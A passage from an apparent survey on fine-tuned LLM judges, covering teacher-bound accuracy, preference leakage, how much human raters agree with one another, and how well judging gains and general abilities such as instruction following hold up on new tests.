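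and h = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) when the errors are independent. Raising a does not simply raise h. At 95% agreement with this teacher, the judge's agreement with people lies between 75% and 85%, and at 100% it is exactly 80%. Once a judge matches its teacher more often than the teacher matches people, closer imitation raises the floor but lowers the ceiling.

These numbers are realistic. JudgeLM-33B agreed with GPT-4 on about 90% of its validation pairs, and GPT-4 matched 79.9% of the MT-Bench votes in the Prometheus 2 tests. According to figures quoted in *MindTailor* (2026), people agree with each other on about 81% of MT-Bench pairs when ties are excluded and 63% when ties are included.

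Where a judge's agreement with people falls in the possible range depends on what kind of errors its teacher makes. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training examples, so the judge can learn the teacher's usual verdict without learning the errors. JudgeLM-33B seems to have done this, scoring 75.2% on PandaLM's human-labeled pairs, where GPT-4 scored 66.5%. If its 90% agreement with GPT-4 carried over to that test, its score could have been anywhere from 56.5% to 76.5%, so 75.2% is near the top. Many of the errors it avoided were probably GPT-4 verdicts that depended on the order of the answers.

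A labeling model's consistent preferences don't cancel out across many labels. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that student models took on their teachers' value preferences in every combination tested, even though the teachers had only labeled ordinary task data with no opinion questions. A judge can also improve more at matching another model than at matching people. The 7B CompassJudger-1 gained far more on GPT-4o's labels than on English votes from people.

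### Preference leakage

A judge may also favor models trained on answers that a related model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the makers of Auto-J) studied cases where the judge and the model that wrote the answers are the same model, one descends from the other through training, or both belong to the same family. The trained model picks up the writer's style and formatting, and the judge favors them, so the score rises without any improvement in the answers.

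Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, starting from base models so that earlier instruction training couldn't interfere. The three large models then compared the copies' answers to Arena-Hard and to the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

Call the copy trained on model i's answers student i, and let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives it. The preference leakage score for two judges is

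PLS = ½ × [ (W(i, i) − mᵢ)/mᵢ + (W(j, j) − mⱼ)/mⱼ ]

where mᵢ is the average win rate that the two judges give student i. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student, 63.2%, is 16.9% above the corresponding average. The score is the mean of the two, 18.4%.

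Averaged over both benchmarks, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. The score for Llama and Gemini was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was −0.1% and 1.7%. Leakage is therefore not universal, and among these three models, both pairs with large scores include Gemini.

The score was lower when the judge and writer were more distantly related. These results are for the Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original models.

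| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Style explains part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

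The leakage score can't show which judge is wrong, because two judges with different but reasonable preferences would produce the same pattern. To test this, Li and colleagues used human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's errors leaned toward one side by 17.8 points, and a correction fitted on separate examples reduced this to 7.3. However, their appendix describes the other answer in each pair as GPT-4's own. If so, the figure may reflect GPT-4's preference for its own writing.

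With fine-tuned judges, the judge is the model that learned from another. Prometheus, for example, learned from GPT-4's verdicts and may have to grade models that learned from GPT-4's answers. The paper's definition covers this case, but in its experiments where one model learned from another, the models under test were trained on the judge's answers, and no judge was trained on a teacher's verdicts. Verdicts may also pass on less of a teacher's style than answers do. The leakage score was 5.2% when the students learned from the large models' preferences through DPO, compared with 23.6% when they learned from those models' answers through SFT. Since that result concerns the models under test, we still don't know whether a judge trained on verdicts inherits the bias.

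One precaution is to take the test labels from a model unrelated to the teacher, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) does. In this test too, the student outperformed its teacher, with the small ranking model scoring 0.771 on a measure of ranking quality and the teacher scoring 0.577. But the test labels still came from a model, not from people.

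### Which people, and how closely they agree

One problem with human labels is that different groups of people can disagree almost completely. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated on four qualities. Ratings from Qwen2.5-32B, which had no judge training, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

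Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowdworkers were not rating at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. As judge size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The two groups followed different procedures, and the experts saw one another's scores before a second round, so Narayanan can't say why the groups diverged. But a developer could report either strong agreement with humans or almost none for the same judge, depending on which group they compared it with.

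Even within one group, researchers usually combine the ratings into a single label, which can make a judge look better than a person. Suppose three people rate an answer 2, 3 and 5. The median is 3, so a judge that gives 3 gets a perfect score even though two of the three people gave different ratings. Researchers often compare the judge's agreement with this label to people's agreement with each other, although matching one person's rating is harder than matching a combined label.

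He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, gave people the same advantage. They compared each rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores, which provides a matched human reference. They applied this to existing ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes explaining a change to software) and code readability. GPT-4-turbo judged the summaries, GPT-4 the commit messages and Mistral Large the readability. All three are general models. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

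| Items | Judge with pooled label | Person with person | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, what changed (400) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed (400) | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Contested items only (200) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Code readability (124) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Python summaries, content, contested items (68) | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

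In the second and fourth rows, the judge beats people under the usual comparison and falls behind under the matched one, though the readability difference is not statistically significant. On the contested explanations of why code changed, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.24 to a statistically insignificant 0.06. Comparing GPT-4 with one rater at a time leaves it a small but significant lead of 0.07.

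GPT-4-turbo's apparent win in the last row could come from how the items were chosen. This group contains items on which the raters disagreed, so the raters must score badly against one another, while a judge that played no part in the selection isn't affected in the same way. To test this, He and colleagues treated one held-out rater as the judge and selected contested summaries using only the other two raters' disagreement. The held-out rater also appeared to beat the other two, by 0.39, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries and against the same two raters.

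Even on items where people agree with each other, the judges clearly fall short of full agreement with them. All three raters gave the same content score to 183 of the Python summaries, and GPT-4-turbo's agreement with those scores was 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also found that a judge's agreement with people depends heavily on how much the people agree with each other. Even where all five raters gave the same label, its judge's agreement with them was 0.63 on a graded scale and 0.93 on a yes-or-no question.

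He and colleagues also propose a single score that compares the judge with individual raters and gives contested items less weight:

HCA = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − Cᵢ)

For item i, Dᵢ is the judge's average distance from the raters, Cᵢ is the raters' average distance from one another, and Rᵢ is the distance expected from random scoring. The weight wᵢ is Rᵢ − Cᵢ, or 0 if that is negative. If three raters all give a 5, the judge gives a 4, and random scoring is 2 points away on average, the score for that item alone is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. The open model QwQ-32B scored 0.914 on why code changed, compared with 0.869 for GPT-4 and 0.746 for GPT-5.5, so a newer or stronger model is not necessarily closer to people.

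None of these judges had judge training, but pooled labels can flatter fine-tuned judges in the same way.

### Judges trained on human labels

Developers can avoid a teacher's biases by training on human labels. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum and labeled the story with more upvotes as the winner. On 2,480 later pairs, a Llama 8B judge that outputs only a score and a Qwen 7B judge that names the winner both picked the winner about 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training, did so 73% of the time, and untrained Llama and Qwen models of the same sizes did so 58% and 60% of the time.

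These are large gains, but upvotes reflect the tastes of one forum. Fein and colleagues also had the Llama judge pick the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the two. The crowdworkers chose the judge's favorite 57% of the time and its least favorite 41%. Some of the judge's skill carried over, but much less than you would expect from the 78% figure. The raters and the kind of story both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

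Human critiques are scarcer than votes. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only a vote for the preferred answer. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B and averaged their accuracy over seven judging benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| SFT on the human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the right verdict | 65.9% | 67.4% |
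| Full method, with an added reward for the critique | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Training the smaller judge to imitate the human critiques made it slightly worse. The full method instead uses them to learn what a good critique should cover, then rewards the judge for covering those things correctly. This gained about 3 points over rewarding the verdict alone. The method still used a larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, as a teacher to convert the human critiques into lists of things to cover.

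Human labels can also improve a judge's verdicts without changing the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical correction to a judge's outputs, for cases with too few labels for fine-tuning. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a small classifier on the internal activity of 50 unmodified judges. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the judges' own verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, while the classifier's matched 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9% on those pairs, but the classifier still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. A judge that disagrees with people may therefore already contain much of the information it needs to agree with them.

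### Fitting a judge to one group's policy

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, tried to match how one group of raters scores answers. They trained soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors placed before the text of the prompt, and left the model's weights unchanged. Three annotators rated chatbot replies from English conversations with shoppers, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The training target was the rounded average of their ratings. The dataset had 9,615 replies for training and 1,941 for testing.

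They trained a separate soft prompt of 32 vectors for each of the three qualities on each of four models, which had 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. In all 12 cases, the model agreed with the annotators more with the soft prompt than with a plain rubric. Qwen 3.5 9B also beat GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three qualities, although the GPT models had only the short rubric and no examples of the annotators' ratings. The reported results also slightly favor the soft prompts, because each result comes from whichever of two starting points did better on the test set.

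Much of the gain came from correcting basic errors in applying the scale. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 on toxicity, partly because it applied the scale backwards. Giving it the annotators' full written guideline raised this to 0.64 without any training, and the soft prompt reached about 0.75. The soft prompts beat the full guideline in the other cases too, so the ratings contained information missing from the written instructions.

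The only evidence that the learned policy carries over to other annotators is for toxicity. Janusko and colleagues tested those soft prompts on 940 texts from ToxiGen, a dataset with its own human ratings and no shopping conversations. Agreement improved for all four models, reaching 0.62 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the soft prompts, three of the four had negative agreement. The untrained models got only the short rubric in this test, so some of the improvement may again come from reading the scale correctly. Janusko and colleagues didn't test whether a soft prompt trained on some annotators predicts the ratings of others on the same conversations, or compare the judges with a held-out annotator.

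## Whether the judging gains carry over to new tests

On new tests, fine-tuned judges usually keep some of their lead over models of the same size that were not fine-tuned to judge, but on some they fall behind. How much of the gain carries over depends on whether the benchmark, the questions, the prompt or the models that wrote the answers have changed.

### The same judges on four benchmarks

*CompassJudger-2* compares fine-tuned judges with general models on RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and JudgerBenchV2. On some RMB items, the judge must pick the best of several answers. CompassJudger-2's own developers built JudgerBenchV2.

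| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no judge training | 79.69 | 23.23 | 69.03 | 57.14 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 88.20 | 40.48 | 72.64 | 46.12 |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 90.96 | 63.06 | 73.90 | 60.52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no judge training | 85.61 | 59.84 | 74.99 | 62.97 |
| RISE-Judge-32B | 92.70 | 63.87 | 73.70 | 56.42 |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 92.62 | 65.48 | 72.98 | 62.21 |
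| Skywork-Critic-70B | 93.30 | 50.65 | 65.50 | 52.41 |

The two Qwen models are the base models for CompassJudger-2 but not for RISE-Judge. For RISE-Judge, they only show what a model of the same size can do without being trained as a judge.

RISE-Judge-7B scores 8.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RewardBench and 17 points higher on JudgeBench, but 11 points lower on JudgerBenchV2. Skywork-Critic has the best RewardBench score in the table and the worst scores among the larger models on the other three tests. CompassJudger-2-7B improves on its parent on all four tests. The 32B version gains on RewardBench and JudgeBench but falls slightly behind its parent on RMB and on JudgerBenchV2, its developers' own benchmark. As with Prometheus 2, the stronger parent gained less from judge training.

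RISE-Judge-7B's poor result on JudgerBenchV2 owes a lot to the way the benchmark computes its score. Ten models answer 100 questions from each of ten scenarios, and the judge compares each answer with GPT-4o-mini's. The labels are the majority verdicts of three large open models, so they don't measure agreement with people. The published scores fit the formula

score = ½ × [A + (100 − D)]

where A is the percentage of pairs on which the judge matches the label and D is a penalty for getting the ten models' ranks and numbers of wins wrong. RISE-Judge-7B has an A of 70.08 and a D of 77.85, which gives 46.1. CompassJudger-2-7B has 78.04 and 57.00, which gives 60.5. On individual pairs, then, the gap between the two judges is 8 points rather than 14.

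Most of RISE-Judge-7B's penalty comes from its win counts. It ranked the ten models more accurately than Con-J, another 7B judge, but its win counts were off by more than twice as much. A judge that consistently leaned toward or against GPT-4o-mini would produce this pattern, because the lean would shift all ten win counts in the same direction and leave the ranking mostly intact. *CompassJudger-2* doesn't report A and D for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so RISE-Judge-7B may have matched that model on individual pairs.

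The JudgeBench column warrants even more caution. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models and reports 63.39% for CompassJudger-2-7B, almost exactly its developers' figure. But it reports 57.66% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not 23.23%, which shrinks the gain from 40 points to 6. Its accuracy figures cover only verdicts that could be parsed. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the 23.23% figure suggests that the test behind it counted unreadable verdicts as errors or required the right verdict in both orders. The same doubt applies to the JudgeBench lead over Qwen of RISE-Judge-7B, a model *JudgePanel* didn't test. CompassJudger-2's training data also included judgments of answers to MMLU, a knowledge test closely related to MMLU-Pro, which is one of JudgeBench's sources.

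In the new figures, CompassJudger-2-7B still outscored its parent, by 10 points on RewardBench, by almost 10 on RM-Bench, where the answers differ only subtly in content, and by 2 on PPE, a set of 16,000 multilingual preference pairs. Its consistent accuracy was also higher than that of Llama 3.3 70B, a general model ten times its size, by 9 points on RewardBench and slightly on the other three tests.

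Other judges did worse. JudgeLRM-7B, trained with reinforcement learning, scored below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three of the four tests. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model with no judge training, had a better average rank than every fine-tuned judge except Qian and colleagues' own.

### LLMBar scores without judge training

The early fine-tuned judges scored well below chance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Fine-tuning can explain this only if the models they were tuned from scored higher. *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 general models on LLMBar with a single prompt and averaged each model's accuracy over both orders of the two responses. Here are some of the results.

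| Model, no judge training | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 52.5% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.5% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 97.5% | 84.5% |

Larger Llama 2 models do better on the natural pairs and worse on the adversarial ones. The 7B model is close to guessing on both. The larger two can tell ordinary good answers from bad ones, but they seem to rely on cues such as polish and detail that mislead them on the adversarial pairs. Better prompts didn't fix this. Even with the most elaborate prompts Zeng and colleagues tried, which included rules, criteria and a reference answer the model wrote itself, LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 43.4%.

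Much of the 13B judges' weakness therefore predates fine-tuning. Auto-J, which is built on Llama 2 13B, got about 25% of the adversarial pairs right, compared with 36.4% for the model without judge training. Part of that 11-point gap probably comes from the prompt. Liu and colleagues used a prompt with rules that put following the instruction first, and in Zeng and colleagues' results, such rules raised LLaMA-2-70B-Chat's accuracy from about 28% to 33%.

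For the 7B judges, fine-tuning probably did cause the below-chance result. Llama 2 7B had no clear preference, but the 7B Prometheus judge fine-tuned from that family scored 53% on the natural pairs and about 23% on the adversarial ones. Judge training seems to have given the small model a bias toward polished answers that larger models of the time already had.

Liu and colleagues also tested two later judges and the models they were fine-tuned from. On the adversarial pairs, fine-tuning improved one judge's performance and worsened the other's. InstruSum, the last row, tests whether a judge can pick which of two summaries better meets a specific request.

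| Test | Mixtral-8x7B (parent) | Prometheus 2 8x7B | Llama 3 8B (parent) | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 80.5% | 83.0% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 58.9% | 37.3% | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| MT-Bench | 73.0% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 80.0% |
| InstruSum | 68.7% | 64.4% | 61.7% | 74.8% |

Prometheus 2 gained 2.5 to 3 points on the easier sets and lost almost 22 on the adversarial one, so testing it only on ordinary chat would have missed the loss. OffsetBias improved on the model it was fine-tuned from on every set, including a 36-point gain on the adversarial pairs. Its developers trained it on data meant to counter common judging biases, which is close to what the adversarial pairs test. Its 13-point gain on InstruSum is therefore better evidence that the improvement carries over.

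### Answers from newer models

A judge also has to grade models newer than its training data. Singh and colleagues simulated this with two sets of questions with known answers, DeepScaleR (40,000 olympiad-style math problems) and MMLU-Pro.

On DeepScaleR, four older or smaller models answered 17% to 26% of the questions correctly, and five newer or larger models answered 42% to 50% correctly. The two groups became the "weak" and "strong" sources for the pairs of correct and incorrect answers. Both sources covered the same questions, so differences in the questions can't explain the results.

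Singh and colleagues trained judges from three parent models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, using SFT, DPO or a combination of the two losses. For each parent and method, they trained one judge on weak answers and another on strong answers, with 70,000 examples per judge on DeepScaleR and 10,000 on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o wrote the training judgments, and no judge trained on answers from its own parent.

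Let Acc_e(J_t) be the consistent accuracy of a judge trained on answers from source t and tested on answers from source e. The measures are then

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong)

FutureProof is the change in accuracy when an old judge grades new answers instead of old ones. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining the judge on new answers. BackCompatibility measures whether the retrained judge can replace the old one on old answers, and CompatibilityShift compares the retrained judge's accuracy on old and new answers.

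The table shows the results on math questions that the judges had not seen in training. Guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.06 | 41.91 | 42.21 | 44.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.41 | 33.94 | 40.91 | 39.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT+DPO | 58.47 | 55.29 | 59.27 | 57.60 |
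| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.93 | 41.91 | 43.90 | 42.62 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.41 | 54.86 | 59.15 | 57.15 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT+DPO | 56.72 | 53.26 | 60.86 | 58.82 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.49 | 46.57 | 47.70 | 45.85 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.56 | 65.36 | 69.73 | 66.30 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT+DPO | 71.41 | 65.21 | 71.14 | 68.52 |

FutureProof is negative in all nine rows, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers do worse on newer ones. For Llama with SFT+DPO, FutureProof is 55.29 − 58.47 = −3.18 and RefreshAdvantage is 59.27 − 55.29 = 3.98.

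Before any judge training, the three parent models scored 30.79, 33.81 and 40.75 on the weak answers and 27.76, 29.14 and 38.03 on the strong ones. Their average drop was 3.5 points, close to the trained judges' 3.6. The strong models' pairs seem to be harder for trained and untrained models alike, perhaps because a better model makes less obvious mistakes, so the drop is not evidence that training made the judges narrow. Every judge trained on old answers still beat its untrained parent on the new ones, by 6 to 28 points.

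RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that training data go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same answers. It was positive in every case, at 0.3 to 2 points with SFT and 4 to 7.6 points with DPO or SFT+DPO. By the raw scores, Ministral 8B with SFT+DPO gained the most. The paper's text says Mistral 24B with DPO did, but its gain was 4.4 points by the same scores. The scores also don't support the paper's claim that larger DPO-based judges gain more from retraining, since Llama 3.1 8B gained 7 points with DPO.

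Retraining changed judges' performance on old answers by between −3.3 and +2.1 points (BackCompatibility), so a retrained judge can usually replace the old one. On MMLU-Pro, retraining improved performance by 1.3 to 4.4 points, and both this gain and the drops on newer answers were smaller than on math.

Continuing to train the old judge on new answers takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO and report that it nearly closed the gap to a judge trained from scratch for two of the three models. In raw scores on strong answers, however, the extra training gained 3.3 points for Llama, 0.7 for Mistral 24B and nothing for Ministral, and all three stayed about 4 points behind judges trained from scratch. FutureProof moved close to zero for Ministral, but only because the judge got worse on old answers.

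### Unseen questions

The questions themselves made a larger difference. Singh and colleagues also tested each judge on new answers to questions from its training set, and measured

QuestionGen = Acc_unseen − Acc_seen

with the answers coming from the same source as in training. The result was negative in 29 of 30 comparisons over the two datasets. SFT judges usually lost least, though they also had the least accuracy to lose. Mistral 24B with SFT+DPO lost the most, falling from 81.31% on familiar math questions to 71.14% on new ones.

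Before judge training, the parent models' scores on the two sets of questions differed by at most 1.7 points. The unseen questions therefore weren't much harder, and the judges' gap between the two sets came from training. The judges had probably learned something about the training problems, such as their solutions, that helped them judge even answers they had never read. Mistral 24B still scored 71.14% on new questions, compared with its parent's 38.03%, so most of its gain carried over. But a test that reused training questions would have overstated that gain by about 10 points.

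### A changed prompt

Changing the prompt should expose a judge that has become rigid. *CompassJudger-2* reports a test in which a sentence added to the judging prompt told the judge that "users prefer a more detailed response", so it should choose the more comprehensive answer when both were correct and did what the user asked. RISE-Judge-32B's score on RewardBench's hard chat items fell by 10.67%, while CompassJudger-2 was less sensitive to the change. The paper presents this as evidence that CompassJudger-2 is more robust.

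A judge that ignored new instructions would have kept its score, so the drop suggests that RISE-Judge responded to the sentence. Most of the hard chat items come from LLMBar, where the wrong answer is often longer and more detailed, so a judge that strongly favored detail would get more of them wrong. That would still be a mistake, because detail was supposed to count only when both answers were acceptable, and in LLMBar one of them doesn't follow the item's instruction. But overapplying an instruction is nearly the opposite of the rigidity that critics found in the early judges.

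CompassJudger-2's steadiness is just as ambiguous. It may have applied the condition correctly, or the sentence may have had little effect on it. Its training data included similar requests, in pairs where the better answer depended on a stated style. Testing it on pairs of correct answers, one more detailed than the other, would distinguish the two explanations, because a judge that follows the instruction should change its verdicts on those pairs. The developers also didn't report how the Qwen parent responded to the same sentence.

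In the three-prompt test by Yu and colleagues, RISE-Judge-32B's score barely changed, and the best result came with a long Chinese prompt similar to those used in training. The prompts differed in language and amount of guidance, but they all kept the same criterion for which answer should win. The two results are compatible because RISE-Judge can cope with new wording and still go wrong when the criterion changes.

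### Outside the training domain

Results in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggest that the training method matters when the form of the task changes. The judges learned to answer yes or no about a single image, then had to choose the better of two images on MJ-Bench, a test they hadn't trained on. The SFT judge did badly, although it had trained on the same subjects, safety and the match between image and text. The judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 82.23 on safety, compared with 73.07 for the untrained model, but it was only about a point ahead on matching images to text.

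Gains from SFT can carry over to a new test when its format is closer to the training data. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes an 8B vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, that was fine-tuned on one multilingual judging benchmark to output only a verdict, with no reasoning. It improved by 14% on another benchmark, and was still 10% ahead of the original model when the original was asked for a rationale. Training on bare verdicts can therefore produce a judge that works on more than one dataset.

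*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the effect of fine-tuning varied by criterion. Fine-tuning Latxa 70B, a model built for Basque, slightly improved its correlation with the FLASK labels for conciseness, readability and insightfulness, but reduced it for most other criteria, including factuality. The study recommends using large models without task-specific fine-tuning when the target domain differs from the training data. Latxa is much larger than the judges discussed here, but the pattern fits the LLMBar results, where judges could learn to recognize good style without getting better at checking substance.

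A fine-tuned judge can lose a lot of accuracy on new material and still beat the model it was trained from. When the agents' logs in *Auditing Failure Attribution* continued past their original end, the fine-tuned 1.5B judges lost almost all their accuracy, but the two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B still got roughly 64% and 69% right. Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning lost only 4.5 points but ended lower, at about 46%.

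The accuracy of untrained judges also varies across domains. In *SLMJury*, the best small models judged 92% to 97% of math answers correctly, but 76% to 80% of answers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Qwen3-4B was right 71% of the time on WinoGrande, another commonsense test, when it had to answer within ten tokens, and 95% when it could reason at length. A fine-tuned judge's low score in a new domain may therefore reflect a weakness it shares with the model it was fine-tuned from, or a prompt that allows too little reasoning.

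If developers know the new domain in advance, a small amount of extra training can help. Qian and colleagues trained a 14B judge on about 8,500 simulated panel discussions, in which several models debated a verdict. They then trained it further on 200 to 500 examples related to each benchmark, taken from separate datasets. The extra training raised its accuracy from 74.45% to 77.93% on JudgeBench and by 1 to 2.5 points on the other three tests.

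## How much general capability is lost when it is measured

A judge can do well on unfamiliar judging tests even if fine-tuning has made it worse at other tasks. Few developers check for this, but *CompassJudger-2* reports scores for several judges on six general benchmarks, including IFEval, the kind of test that Yu and colleagues left out when they compared RISE-Judge with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows four of the six, with each judge's difference from the Qwen2.5-Instruct model of the same size in parentheses. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

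| Model | IFEval | Arena-Hard | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.20 | 47.86 | 55.43 | 12.57 |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 44.18 (−29.02) | 35.99 (−11.87) | 51.56 (−3.87) | 12.57 (0) |
| Con-J-7B | 54.90 (−18.30) | 23.49 (−24.37) | 44.74 (−10.69) | 6.59 (−5.98) |
| CompassJudger-2-7B | 74.49 (+1.29) | 53.49 (+5.63) | 52.55 (−2.88) | 14.37 (+1.80) |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.85 | 70.16 | 68.92 | 30.54 |
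| RISE-Judge-32B | 62.85 (−17.00) | 61.52 (−8.64) | 67.88 (−1.04) | 27.54 (−3.00) |
| CompassJudger-2-32B | 79.48 (−0.37) | 83.31 (+13.15) | 69.22 (+0.30) | 25.15 (−5.39) |

RISE-Judge trails Qwen on IFEval, which tests instruction following, by 29 points at 7B and 17 at 32B. Of the 541 prompts, the 7B judge met all the constraints in 239 and the 7B Qwen model in 396. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, the judges trail by only about 4 points at 7B and 1 point at 32B, so a knowledge test alone would have shown almost no loss in the 32B judge.

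### Why a knowledge test can miss the damage

An MMLU-Pro question offers up to ten answers, and the model only has to pick the right one. Most of the facts it needs come from pretraining. IFEval checks the form of the whole answer. If a prompt asks for a letter of at least 300 words without commas, a response that stops at 200 words or uses one comma fails, even if its facts about the subject are right.

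Other kinds of fine-tuning produce the same split. In *MeditronFO* (2026), medical fine-tuning lowered the IFEval scores of five models by 5.5 to 31.4 points. Some MMLU-Pro scores rose, but mostly because the fine-tuned models gave answers in a form the scoring program could read. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) suggests that shorter answers explain part of the loss on IFEval. After SFT on an unrelated task, Qwen3-4B's average answer on IFEval shrank from 1,721 characters to 572.

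The shift also varies between model families. In *CapTrack* (2026), instruction fine-tuning on legal data reduced verbosity by 39% in Gemma models and 36% in Llama models, but by only 3% in Qwen models. Most of the judges with published general scores are Qwen models, so their results may understate what the same training would do to other models.

An example in *CompassJudger-2* shows how poor instruction following can spoil a critique. A user asked for a poem about winter in sentences of exactly five words, without the words "winter" or "snow". RISE-Judge-7B suggested changing "Frost paints silent trees" to "Snow blankets silent trees", which uses a forbidden word. It also praised the poem for having five words per sentence, although four of the five sentences have only four. CompassJudger-2-7B wrongly gave the same praise, so a good IFEval score doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice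 when another model breaks a constraint.

### Whether RISE-Judge and Con-J lost anything

These scores show that RISE-Judge follows instructions badly, but they don't show that judge training caused it, because Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5's base models, not the Instruct models in the table. Neither paper gives IFEval scores for the base models, so we can't tell whether training raised or lowered RISE-Judge's scores, and even the 7B judge's 44% may be an improvement.

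Con-J's apparent losses come from comparing it with a Qwen2.5 model, when its parent is the older Qwen2-7B. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists Qwen2-7B-Instruct at 54.7 on IFEval, 44.1 on MMLU-Pro and 25.0 on Arena-Hard. Con-J scored 54.90, 44.74 and 23.49. The two groups ran their tests separately, so small differences mean little, but the 18-point gap on IFEval disappears when Con-J is compared with the right generation. Con-J seems to have kept nearly all the ability it started with.

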